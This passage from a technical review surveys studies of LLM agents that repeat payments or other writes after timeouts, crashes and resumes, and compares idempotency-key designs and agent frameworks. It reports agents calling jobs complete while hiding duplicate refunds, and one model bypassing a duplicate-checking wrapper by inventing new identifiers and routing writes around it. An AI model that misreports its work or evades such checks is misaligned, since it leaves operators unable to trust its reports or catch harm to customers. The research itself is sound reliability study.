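| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys available, agent decides whether to use them | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys available, harness attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was short and predictable, waiting two minutes worked better than idempotency keys, because agents didn't always use the keys properly. Waiting would be a good remedy, for example, if a payment service promised to finish or discard every refund request within 90 seconds.

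Waiting works much less well when delays vary. An hour was long enough for only 82% of the simulated delays. Li also tested an idealised rule that used information about requests in transit to wait exactly as long as necessary. It succeeded 99% of the time but took 19.5 minutes on average, while the agents with keys needed about one minute. A shop could probably accept an hour's delay on a refund, but it would still pay twice whenever the agent resent a request that was delayed for longer than that.

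### How a lookup can mislead an agent

The frontier models created fewer duplicates when they couldn't look up the result. In episodes where a fault hit a write that did take effect, they duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't look up, compared with 28% of writes with an up-to-date listing and 31% of writes with a listing that lagged.

The difference arose because agents without a lookup asked the operator for help in 87% of these episodes, while agents with one usually relied on it, even though it couldn't show a request still in transit. The operator in LIMBO can see the true records and replies after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has arrived. The result therefore supports asking someone with better information over trusting an incomplete listing. It doesn't show that agents are safer without information in general.

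Li separated the effect of the lag from that of requests in transit by comparing only cases where the reply was lost and the agent checked the listing before resending. In these cases, the duplicate rate was 0.8% with an up-to-date listing and 13.4% with a lagging one.

Agents also misjudged how long to wait. When a write committed late, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them created duplicates. Nearly all were using lagging listings, and they started counting the documented lag when they received the error message. If a listing runs three minutes behind and a write commits 90 seconds after the agent sends it, the write will appear four and a half minutes after the request, so an agent that checks three minutes after a timeout will still find nothing.

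Clear documentation helps prevent duplicates. When Li removed the statements about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate on a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

### Checks built into the harness

If a model doesn't reliably check whether a call took effect before retrying it, the software around the model can. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a tool wrapper that, after an uncertain result, checks whether the intended effect is present and complete. The wrapper resends the request only if the check fails, using the same idempotency key.

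The trial tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated jobs. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The 300 runs covered three levels of fault, with 25 runs for each combination of job, level and method. At the highest level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% for account activation and from 76% to 20% for invoices. It also raised the success rate for account activation from 64% to 100%.

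These improvements are large, but the comparison agent was weak by design. It was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The wrapper was therefore correcting behavior that a stronger model might not show. The paper calls the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but its results for account activation fall just short of the usual threshold at the low and medium fault levels (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622).

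A smaller test examined which part of the wrapper helped. It compared the usual agent with a version that checked but never retried and with the full wrapper:

| Method | Runs with duplicates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 42% | 58% |
| Check, but never retry | 20% | 80% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | 28% | 72% |

In this test, the version that never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, though the test covered only account activation at the medium fault level and used different settings from the main trial. A retry can fix a real failure, but another fault can occur during it.

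Li reproduced this wrapper with the group of four models and found little benefit for the strong ones. In episodes with a fault, every action happened exactly once 77% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, with or without the wrapper. For MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the wrapper raised that share from 59% to 62%. A more elaborate version, which Li calls a guard, raised it to 76%. The guard also attaches keys where possible, looks again after the listing's lag and blocks repeats that it can't verify.

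However, the guard made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits. Once told that the guard would check before allowing an identical retry, the model relied on the check more often and asked the operator for help in only 3% of these cases, down from 12%. The guard couldn't detect requests in transit either, so the duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests that a harness should either attach keys silently or state that the outcome is uncertain, without promising to resolve it.

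Automatic retries in the network library caused more harm than any other condition. With common default settings, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% across the four models. The library repeated the write before the model could check whether the first attempt had gone through.

### Preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash

An idempotency key can prevent a second refund, but the shop may still not know whether the first one happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems by removing safeguards from a harness one group at a time.

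Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 cases and replayed them through each version of the harness, so no model took part in the fault trials. The actions changed records in a small database by adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, or moving a case to a new status if it still had the expected old one. Xu killed processes, disrupted replies and caused storage errors, and counted the effects using a record kept separate from the harness's ledger. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. The counts below are per platform.

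The full harness checks authorization and records each action in a ledger before sending it. It also sends an idempotency key, which the database enforces. After a crash, it queries the database to check whether the action took effect, a step that Xu calls *reconciliation*. Three simpler versions have neither the ledger nor any protection against repeated actions.

When the harness crashed after an effect or received the same action again, the full version produced no repeated effects in 200 trials, while each simpler version produced 117. In 100 follow-up trials with lost or delayed replies, the full version again produced none and each simpler version produced 66. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update here, but no status changes, because the database rejected a change once the old status no longer matched. A conditional write protects a refund in the same way. Some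 repeated ticket updates left the ticket with the same final value, so the counts measure repeated writes rather than harm.

The more informative trials removed only part of the full harness:

| Version | Repeated effects | What happened after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0 of 200 | It resolved all 100 crashes that followed an effect |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | All 100 of those crashes left an ambiguous outcome |
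| Without the action ledger and related parts | 0 of 300 | All 170 effects in one comparison had no finished record, and recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials |

Suppose the shop's harness sends the $40 refund with K1 and crashes after the payment service commits it. If the harness has no reconciliation, it will find an unfinished refund in its ledger when it restarts and will not resend it. The customer has received the correct amount, but the shop doesn't know that. Somebody may then refund the customer again by hand, or leave the case open indefinitely.

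This is compatible with Li's second proof because the two describe different policies. Li's agent keeps resending the request under the same key until it gets an answer, and so learns what happened. Xu's harness treats an unfinished action as ambiguous and, without reconciliation, never queries the service about it. A harness can recover by resending the request under K1 or by querying the refund. Both require a record of K1 that survives the crash and a rule for using it.

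The additional safeguards made the system much slower. The full harness completed 3.0 operations per second on Windows, while the simplest version completed 20.6. On Linux the figures were 41.9 and 318.8. Xu didn't measure how much of the slowdown came from each part, and the Windows machine was writing to a USB drive. The slowdown would hardly matter to a shop that issues a few refunds a minute, but it could matter to an agent that updates thousands of records.

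The full harness also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence of it. When Xu caused faults in saving that evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. In 25 trials of one comparison, the simplest version finished correctly, while the full harness produced the right effect but couldn't close its record of the action.

All the trials reuse the same 24 cases, so their large number makes the evidence look more varied than it is. The same researcher also built the harness, its simpler versions and the database. The results are convincing about how this harness behaves, but they don't establish how often another one would fail.

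### Reports and scores that conceal duplicates

A person who reads only the agent's final report will usually miss a duplicate. In the main part of Li's experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the job as completed in 90% of these episodes. In 80% of them, it reported completion and also listed no actions as uncertain, although the reporting tool called for such a list.

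According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi et al., 2026) treats duplicates that follow a crash as an *output-commit problem*. In this old computing problem, a program that may crash and return to an earlier state must decide when to release output that it can't take back. In 30 live runs, the agents' reports of completion did not reveal duplicated effects.

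Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the scoring program for τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, accepted a duplicated refund. An agent can therefore refund a customer twice and still get credit for the task, so developers who choose a model by its score cannot tell whether it avoids this mistake.

In the same study, 29 of 66 recoveries used a newly generated key. Agents in LIMBO almost never changed a key once they had sent it. One likely reason is that their conversations were intact, so they could see the original key when they retried. Mohammadi and colleagues propose that the software running the agent should control the identity of each action. Li similarly advises that a harness should fix one key for each intended action and override any other key the model supplies.

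### Better models or stronger guarantees from services

Better models clearly make fewer duplicate writes after faults that Li groups together because an immediate lookup can resolve them, such as a lost reply or a misleading server error. The older GPT-4.1 duplicated 83% of writes after these faults, though it completed only part of the experiment. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated none. For this group of faults, the choice of model accounts for 53% of the variation that Li's statistical analysis explains.

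Stronger models also follow an explicit guarantee more reliably. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timed-out request, its valid key and a clear statement of what the key guaranteed. Some prompts also included an invalid second key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in every decision. GPT-5.6 Luna used it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. Developers can avoid this weakness by not letting the model choose the key.

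A better model can still reduce duplicates somewhat when writes commit late. GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of these episodes, and the other frontier models did so in 46% to 72%. But an agent without an idempotency key avoids these duplicates mainly by not resending the request. Of the 84 episodes in which agents did not resend a late write, 99% ended with exactly one effect. If the network had lost those requests instead, not resending them would have left the work undone unless someone else resolved the uncertainty.

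Some of the models' caution also came from the instructions. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once for six models, their duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Most users won't include such a sentence when they ask an agent to refund $40, for example.

A better model cannot stop redelivery of a write that has no key. In Li's analysis of late commits and redelivery together, the tool's own rules account for 81% of the explained variation and the model for 8%. Li also tested a reference system that could see requests in transit and block unnecessary retries. With the ordinary services, it produced exactly-once results in 87% of episodes with a fault, and nearly all of the remaining duplicates came from redelivery. That rose to 99% once every non-idempotent write accepted a key and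 the guard attached it.

Sending a key has no effect if the service ignores it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) show this in *UndoBench* with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They removed the service's reply after a write had succeeded. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and adding a key to every write reduced this only to 45%. Only three of the twelve tasks used services that recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates, while five of the other nine produced one every time. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the improvement in recovery was too uneven to be statistically clear.

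*UndoBench* also found that retries with a key for each call failed, as blind retries did, when a fault struck partway through a task made up of several changes. This is consistent with a condition in Li's second proof, which requires an interrupted batch to resume where it stopped. A refund tool that pays the customer, updates the order and sends an email therefore needs more than a key on the payment.

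*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) explains why agents depend on services in this way. In a traditional database system, the participants follow a recovery procedure that eventually settles an uncertain transaction. An outside tool doesn't take part in such a procedure, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides a way to resolve it, such as a status query, a safe retry or an undo operation that first checks whether there is anything to undo. Without that check, an agent that tries to reverse a refund that never happened may charge the customer another $40.

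Trofimov and Novikov also examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol's official registry. They conclude that the protocol's standard labels can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out such failures.

The evidence favours enforcement by the service wherever requests can arrive late or twice. A better model is still useful when a service offers only a lookup, and it is more likely to ask for help at the right time. The harness must also attach the key to the first request and preserve it. With GPT-5.6 Sol and keys on every non-idempotent write, Li found no duplicates in the minimal harness or any of the three production harnesses.

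### What simulated services cannot show

None of these experiments measures how often agents duplicate real payments. LIMBO's 56% is the share of late-commit episodes that ended in a duplicate, and the experiment caused those late commits on purpose. If one refund request in 10,000 committed late, that rate would imply about 56 duplicates per million requests. Calculating the real figure for a particular service requires knowing how often it commits late. Similarly, the 84% success rate after an hour in the waiting experiment depends on the range of delays Li chose, although any fixed wait will sometimes fail if delays have no upper limit.

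Simulated services may also meet their guarantees more consistently than real ones do. The key store used by Liu and colleagues never deletes a key, so it can't be used to test what happens when an agent retries after its key has been deleted. LIMBO's operator always answers correctly when available, while a real supervisor might consult the same outdated refund listing as the agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* used checks written by researchers who knew exactly what a correct result looked like. Xu's trials ran on a single machine and didn't include power loss, hardware failure or many agents working at once.

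The researchers also chose where each fault would occur. Real agents can have similar problems without a crash or a lost reply. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an ordinary error in the agent's code can stop the code after some of its writes have taken effect, and the agent may then rewrite the code and run all of it again.

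## What recorded runs show about repeated work and the choice of key

Suppose an agent writes a block of code that refunds $40, adds a note to the order and emails the customer. The refund goes through, but a misspelled field name stops the block at the note, and the block returns only an error to the agent. If the agent corrects the spelling and runs the whole block again, the customer gets a second $40 refund.

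In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov looked for failures of this kind in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated shopping, mail, payment and file applications. None of the faults were injected. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 code blocks with at least one write before the line that failed. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the writes again.

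### How often a rewritten block did harm

Repeating a write can be harmless or even necessary, so the researchers had to check what each recovery did to the applications' databases. They found 1,917 candidate cases with a slightly improved search, 1,403 from models released before 2025 and 514 from models released in 2025 or 2026. They drew 100 cases at random from each group.

They then replayed the recorded code and saved snapshots of the databases before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. In 145 of the 200 cases, a matching change between the first two snapshots confirmed that a write had taken effect before the error. The changes between the second and third snapshots showed what the agent did next.

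Two language models independently labelled each recovery, using a summary that did not identify the agent. A recovery counted as harmful if it made a change the task did not allow. For example, buying the wrong product was harmful, but swapping products in the cart without buying them was not. The models agreed in 169 of 200 cases, and the researchers settled the other 31 using the database. One researcher also labelled 60 undisputed cases without seeing the earlier labels and matched them in 59.

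Of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to harm that was still there at the end of the run:

| Model | Confirmed cases | Harmful | Duplicated effect | Deletion | Wrong first-time write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B | 56 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Five other models | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 143 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

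Recoveries were harmful in 18 of 61 cases for the older models and 12 of 82 for the newer ones, a raw rate of 21% overall. Recoveries by the older models make up most of the candidates, so weighting the two groups by their share of the candidates raises the rate to 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

This estimate is weak evidence about current models, because only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involve models from 2026. The newer group is mostly gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that appears in a single configuration, so the study can't show whether newer models in general cause different kinds of harm or only this one does. Without gpt-oss-20b, 19 of 66 recoveries were harmful, but nearly all of those came from models of the GPT-4 generation.

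The estimate also leaves out most of the writes that resemble a refund. The snapshots only partly covered the mail, payment and file applications, and 136 of the 145 confirmed cases come from the shopping application. Among 48 cases that could not be confirmed from the snapshots, 20 recoveries were harmful, and 15 of these followed writes to the partly covered applications. The study cannot show that the failed block caused all the harm, because an agent may order the wrong product just from planning badly.

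### What a search for repeated calls missed

Looking for repeated calls might catch bad recoveries. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that flags a recovery if the first new block calls the same function as a write that had already succeeded, provided that the function creates or accumulates something. Its flags were correct 91% of the time, and it found 75% of the duplications.

But it found only 41% of all the harmful recoveries, and 15% of those in the newer group. Of the 30 it missed, 23 were deletions and wrong first-time writes. In some runs, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. In another, it saved an address with the text of a message in place of the street. An idempotency key doesn't prevent mistakes like these, because the service has never seen the request before.

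### Identical requests and the same intention

A key can help prevent the duplications only if the repeated request carries the same key as the original. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, by Trofimov and Novikov, separates the logical operation from the attempts at it, as Jarmak does, but a service receives only the requests, which may not show whether they belong to the same operation. When a customer returns two broken $40 lamps bought on one charge, the requests for the two refunds may be identical. A model may also retry a single refund but change the reason from "damaged item" to "item arrived broken", so that the retry looks like a new request.

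A reworded retry should therefore get the original key, because under a new key the customer would be paid twice. A second legitimate $40 refund should get a new key, because reusing the old one would leave the customer $40 short.

| How the system makes the key | Reworded retry | Second legitimate $40 refund on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | Pays twice if the model writes a new key | Suppressed if the model reuses the old key |
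| Hash of all arguments | Pays twice | Suppressed if the reason is also identical |
| Hash of charge, amount and currency | Returns the original refund | Suppressed |
| Hash of all arguments and a time window | Pays twice | Suppressed if identical and in the same window |
| Position of the step in the workflow | Returns the original refund if the same step runs again, but pays twice if the model adds a new step | Paid if it has its own step |
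| Harness assigns one per intended refund | Returns the original refund | Paid |

The results for a reworded retry are based on the assumptions that the first refund went through and that the service ignores the reason given for the refund when it checks a repeated key.

### Keys written by the model

The model is the only part of the system that may have access to the reason for a call, so it is a natural source for the key. But it has to identify a retry as the same intended action and copy the original key correctly, and in the fault-injection studies, models generated new keys for retries.

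Trofimov and Novikov tried model-supplied identifiers in a small pilot. They had gpt-oss-20b continue 17 of the confirmed cases from the point after the failed block. Ten of these cases had a harmful recovery, and in the other seven repeating a call was legitimate. The model could send its writes through a wrapper, giving each operation an identifier. When the model reused an identifier, the wrapper returned the stored result if the arguments were the same and reported a conflict if they had changed.

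Of the 17 continuations, 6 were harmful without the wrapper and 5 with it. The model sent 503 of its 823 write requests around the wrapper, so the researchers also tried rejecting every such request. No writes then bypassed the wrapper, but 7 continuations were harmful. These small differences could easily be noise. In the two additional harmful continuations, every write went through the wrapper and either had a new identifier or was a wrong first-time change.

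In another version of the pilot, the researchers assigned identifiers in advance to the calls in the failed block. The wrapper reported three conflicts when the model repeated finished work, and each time the model got past the conflict by making up a new identifier. Supplying a correct identifier is not enough if the model can replace it after a conflict. The pilot used only one small model and one prompt. A stronger model might do better, but a shop would still be relying on it to keep track.

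### Keys computed from the arguments

Software can compute the key from the call, as AWS's Powertools does, to avoid relying on the model's memory. For agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. It warns against using timestamps or random identifiers generated during a retry, because they give each attempt a different key.

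AWS's recipe works when a program repeats the same request. If a model writes a new reason, the body changes and so does the key. Including the workflow's identifier gives different keys to two lamp refunds handled in different workflows, but not to two identical refunds in the same workflow.

Leaving the reason out of the key fixes the problem of rewording. Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool API* allows this, and a repeated key returns the stored result for 24 hours by default. If a refund tool built its key from only the charge, amount and currency, a reworded retry would return the result of the original refund. A legitimate refund for the second lamp that afternoon would also return that result, and no second refund would be issued.

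No choice of fields avoids this conflict entirely. Any key computed only from the request will be the same for two identical requests, even if the shop owes both refunds. Adding a field such as the reason may separate them, but then each refund's key stays the same only if the model describes the lamp in the same words every time.

Trofimov and Novikov estimated how the conflict would have played out in the recorded runs. They listed 132 harmful writes in the 30 harmful recoveries and checked whether each matched an earlier successful call with the same arguments. They also counted matches among writes that the task required. They used three ways of comparing arguments:

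| Arguments compared | Harmful writes matched | Recoveries with every harmful write matched | Required writes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except login details | 100 of 132 | 14 of 30 | 250 |
| The same, ignoring six option flags | 104 of 132 | 16 of 30 | 254 |
| Only the target, quantity and amount | 118 of 132 | 18 of 30 | 254 |

The broadest comparison caught more duplicates partly because gpt-oss-20b had saved copies of one address under new names. But that comparison ignored the name and street, so it would have treated any two new addresses as the same. Each of the three comparisons missed at least one harmful write in every one of the six recoveries that involved a wrong first-time write.

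The required writes all changed the shopping cart. They occurred in 30 confirmed cases, and in 23 of those the agent had done no harm. An agent might empty the cart after the shop rejected an order and then need to add the same product again. Partial refunds accumulate similarly. A key made from the arguments would have put necessary work at risk in more cases than it would have fully protected. The researchers didn't run these keys live, and an agent that met a refusal might have changed its arguments to get around it.

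Some systems include the current state in the key. Fungies is a sales platform that issues refunds through Stripe. Its documentation page, *Refund order payment*, describes a default key made from the amount, reason, metadata and the order's refund state. The first lamp's refund changes that state, so an identical refund for the second lamp gets a new key. But a retry also gets a new key if the first refund succeeded and the reply was lost. Fungies warns that a retry without an explicit key can then refund the customer twice, and tells callers to send their own stable key.

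### Adding a time window

A time window is meant to separate retries, which usually come quickly, from legitimate repeats, which usually come later. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana use one in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, with this formula:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The last item is the time interval in which the request falls, but the paper doesn't specify how long the interval is. With one-minute intervals, a refund sent at 12:00:59 and an identical retry at 12:01:01 get different keys, so the service pays both. But two legitimate refunds at 12:01:05 and 12:01:50 get the same key, so the service pays only one.

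More generally, let the interval last *w* seconds and let a second identical request follow the first after *d* seconds, with *d* less than *w*. If the first request is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, the second gets a new key with probability *d*/*w* and the same key with probability 1 − *d*/*w*. The table applies this to a retry after 30 seconds and a legitimate refund after five minutes:

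| Length of interval | Chance that the retry pays twice | Chance that the legitimate refund is suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 92% |

Powertools starts the window at the first request, which removes the fixed boundary. The window can still be too short to catch a slow retry, or so long that it treats an intended request for a second lamp as a repeat.

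The wrapper that Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested is safer than you would expect from the formula alone. It receives one key for each call and reuses that key when it retries, even if the clock has passed into the next interval. The danger arises when something computes the key again, such as a harness restarting after a crash or a model calling the tool again. Their experiment doesn't show how much the key contributed, because they never tested it separately from the wrapper's other checks.

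### Keys from the step's position

Workflow software can identify a call by where it occurs instead of what it contains. Temporal makes software that runs long workflows and retries steps, called activities, when they fail. Its *Activity Definition* suggests making an idempotency key by combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity. This key stays the same when Temporal retries the activity and differs between workflow runs.

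This works for both lamps if each refund is a separate activity. It can also work when the model rewords the request. If an activity gets the refund's details from the model, sends the request, and fails after the payment, the model may give a different reason when the activity runs again, but the key stays the same. If one activity sends both lamp refunds, it needs to add something to the key to tell them apart.

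The method fails when the model chooses the next step. If the model responds to an error by calling the refund tool again, the workflow creates a new activity with a new identifier, and the customer gets $80. Restarting the whole workflow has the same effect because the new run also has a new identifier.

Developers also need to know whether their software ever reuses an identifier. In *Is a system generated activity id suitable to use as an idempotency key?*, a Temporal user noticed that the documentation allowed a workflow run to reuse an activity's identifier, but was unsure whether this applied to system-generated identifiers. If it did, two legitimate refunds could share a key. The user's alternative was a random identifier generated by the workflow that stays the same on replay.

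Similarly, Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, advises developers to check once for each agent framework whether it assigns a new identifier when it runs a tool call again. Khan also considers a hash of the arguments a sound basis for a key, because a framework that replays the same code produces the same arguments. That reasoning holds for replay, but it doesn't cover the AppWorld agents, because they rewrote their code.

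### One key for each intended action

Li recommends the remaining option, in which the harness creates a key when the shop first decides to make a refund, saves it, and attaches it to every attempt. The harness then needs a way to detect that a new call is a retry.

It can do so if the intention has an identifier outside the conversation. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* suggests that the order number can serve as the key for submitting an order. That works because the shop intends to submit each order once. One of Khan's examples uses the order number for refunds. That would be too coarse here because both lamps belong to the same order, so the shop needs a number for each returned item.

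Suppose the returns system lists the lamps as R1 and R2. The harness saves key K1 for R1 before sending the first refund. If the model asks again to refund R1, the harness sends K1 again, even if the model words the reason differently. If the model changes the amount to $45, the harness still doesn't create a new key, and it must find out what happened to the first request before anyone changes the amount. The refund for R2 gets K2, even if its other arguments are the same as R1's.

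The model can still give R1 instead of R2, in which case the second customer refund never happens. But it can't create a new refund by adding "-retry1" to a key, because the harness accepts only return numbers that the returns system has issued. If a customer just writes in a chat that "the other one broke too", there is no return number yet, and somebody has to decide whether this is a new claim before the harness can give it a key.

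What happens after a mistake depends partly on how the service responds to a repeated key. Khan's system rejects a repeated key as a duplicate, so a wrongly suppressed refund at least produces a visible error. Square's service returned the earlier refund, which looked like success. For a true retry, though, returning the earlier result is more useful.

Khan says mistakes with keys fail safely because no mistake can make the system release the same key twice. But that doesn't protect a refund that has received two different keys. Khan acknowledges that using a new key for each attempt removes the protection against replay, which in the shop's case means paying $80.

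The case for keys assigned by the harness rests mainly on this reasoning and on the failures of the alternatives. Xu's harness gave every action a stable identity and produced no repeated effects, but it replayed saved model responses, so no model could reword a call after a fault. Neither Xu nor Trofimov and Novikov tested a live agent whose harness recognised a rewritten call as the same intended action.

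## Tests of frameworks that pause, crash and resume

After a restart, a harness can resend a refund under its original key only if the key was saved and the run resumes at a sensible point. Many developers rely on a framework for both. The framework saves the agent's progress, waits for a person's answer and continues later, perhaps on another machine. These frameworks differ in how much work they repeat when they resume, and some repeat work that they are documented to skip.

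### How a run pauses and continues

In LangGraph, a developer divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. A node that needs approval calls the function `interrupt` with a question for the supervisor. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, this function stops the node, and LangGraph saves the run's state under a thread ID. When the supervisor answers, the application loads that state and passes in the answer, which `interrupt` returns.

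On resuming, LangGraph reruns the whole node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing. Anything the node did before the pause happens twice. LangGraph's checkpoint doesn't cover the payment service's records, so if the node paid the $40 refund and then paused to ask about adding a $10 voucher, the customer would get another $40 as soon as the supervisor answered.

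Work placed after an approval can repeat too. Suppose one node handles both broken lamps:

```python
def refund_returns(state):
    for item in ["R1", "R2"]:
        answer = interrupt(f"Refund $40 for {item}?")
        if answer == "approve":
            refund(charge="ch_120", amount=4000)
```

After the first approval, the node restarts, pays for R1 and pauses at R2. After the second approval, it restarts and LangGraph supplies the saved answer for R1, so the node pays for R1 again before it pays for R2. The customer receives $120 instead of $80, and the payment service accepts all three refunds because they add up to the original charge. With *n* approved items, this code makes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 payments instead of *n*.

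LangGraph matches saved answers to pauses by their order in the node, so if the list of items changed order between the two answers, the approval for R1 would go to R2. LangChain tells developers to keep the order fixed.

It also advises them to put side effects after the pause, in separate nodes where possible. LangChain's *Durable execution* suggests wrapping each side effect in a *task*, a unit of work whose result LangGraph stores and reuses when the code runs again. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer on the company's forum asked whether a node could instead detect that it was resuming. The developer had found an internal flag for this, but it also switched on during ordinary retries.

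Tasks would fix the loop above, but they wouldn't help if a crash came after the refund and before LangGraph stored its result. LangChain says an unfinished task runs again, so it recommends idempotency keys. The chance of losing a result also depends on when LangGraph saves. It can save before each new step starts, while the next step runs, or only when the run stops. With the last setting, a crash can lose the records of several completed refunds.

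If the harness saved K1 for R1 and K2 for R2 before the first pause, the loop would still send three requests, but the payment service would return the result of the original refund when it received K1 again.

### Six requirements for resuming a run

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan proposes six properties a framework should have if developers rely on its pauses to hold payments. A *branch* here is a separate continuation of a run from an earlier checkpoint.

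| Property | What it requires for the refund |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state, or from an equal state rebuilt from saved records |
| Effect exactly-once | A refund that has gone through does not happen again on the same branch |
| Fork determinism | If the supervisor deliberately reopens the decision on a new branch, that branch follows the new answer |
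| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks the declared format |
| Consume-once | One pause accepts one answer, and a repeat of that answer has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

Khan adds a requirement that the run must eventually finish, because a framework that refused every attempt to resume would satisfy all six.

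Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose an "approve" message arrives for a pause that the supervisor has already approved. It may be a network duplicate, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which should issue a refund there. If the two messages are identical, the framework must treat them the same way and will get one of them wrong. Choosing at random would still fail at least half the time in one of the two cases. Khan concludes that the message must show the caller's intention, for example with a branch number or an idempotency key.

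To check that the six properties can all hold at once, Khan modelled an ideal framework in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and permitted steps. A *model checker* examined every state the system could reach. The smallest version had three tasks, a pause at the second, two possible answers and one crash, which gave 59 distinct states. A larger version with ten tasks had 7.4 million. Every property held in both versions, and a machine-checked proof extends the result to runs of any size.

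Khan also added faults seen in real frameworks, one at a time, to learn which properties each one broke. When recovery restarted from the first task, the checker found a violation within a few steps, in which task 1 ran, the system crashed and task 1 ran again. This fault also broke prefix continuation and consume-once.

These results are about Khan's design, not directly about any product. The main model also couldn't represent two processes using one approval at the same time, because it treated the use of an approval as a single indivisible step. Khan added a second model to cover that case after finding it in practice.

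### Promises and behaviour in five frameworks

Khan tested the frameworks with short Python programs that contained no language model, so the results didn't depend on a model's output. Each program counted its effects outside the framework's own state.

| Framework and version | What its documentation promised | What Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps do not run again | True after a pause, but completed work ran again after a crash |
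| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A restored run skips completed work | A completed method ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again | It did, though a two-step design avoided this |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | No effects repeated, but a run that crashed inside a step could not resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The application stores the state and reloads it | Reloading the same state twice caused no new effects |

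A developer who moved the refund agent to another framework without changing the refund code could therefore lose a promise of no repeats and get a warning about them instead.

LangGraph saved the completed task's result and used such results when resuming from a pause but, surprisingly, not when recovering from a crash. In a two-task run with five save operations, a crash after any of the first four led LangGraph to repeat completed work.

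CrewAI's failure would be harder for a shop to notice. After a crash, CrewAI rebuilt the run's state from its starting values and ran the completed method again, so its internal total came out right. If that method had paid the $40 refund, the run would show $40 even though the customer had received $80. Khan found this in every release tested that could restore a checkpoint this way.

When Khan returned to a saved pause and answered it differently, LangGraph recorded the second answer but acted on the first. A supervisor who reopened a $40 approval and changed it to $20 could therefore cause another $40 refund. The fault occurred in all 80 runs that Khan carried out with two Claude models, and it was present in five LangGraph releases from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. LangGraph reuses the first recorded answer so that repeating an answer is harmless, but this also prevents it from acting on a new one.

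Khan tested a crash during a pause in three frameworks. In all three, the pending question survived and the approved action ran once. Recovery was also deterministic in LangGraph, the only framework where Khan tested this.

The tests show that these faults exist in particular versions, but not how often they occur in deployed agents. Some of the programs reproduced bugs that users had already reported, so they were more likely to find failures than randomly chosen workflows would be.

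### What the documentation now promises

The frameworks have changed since Khan installed the tested versions in July 2026. LangChain's documentation now covers features from LangGraph 1.2.12. It warns that a node can repeat an effect if it fails after committing the effect but before finishing. This warning covers unfinished nodes, but Khan found that completed work could run again. LangChain doesn't announce a fix for that fault.

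LangChain also advises teams that keep approvals in a separate system. The agent should submit the refund for approval in one node, save the request's identifier, and then pause in another node. When the run resumes, the agent should look up the decision in the approval system rather than treat the resume message as permission. This prevents a restarted node from submitting a second approval request, provided LangGraph saved the first request's identifier.

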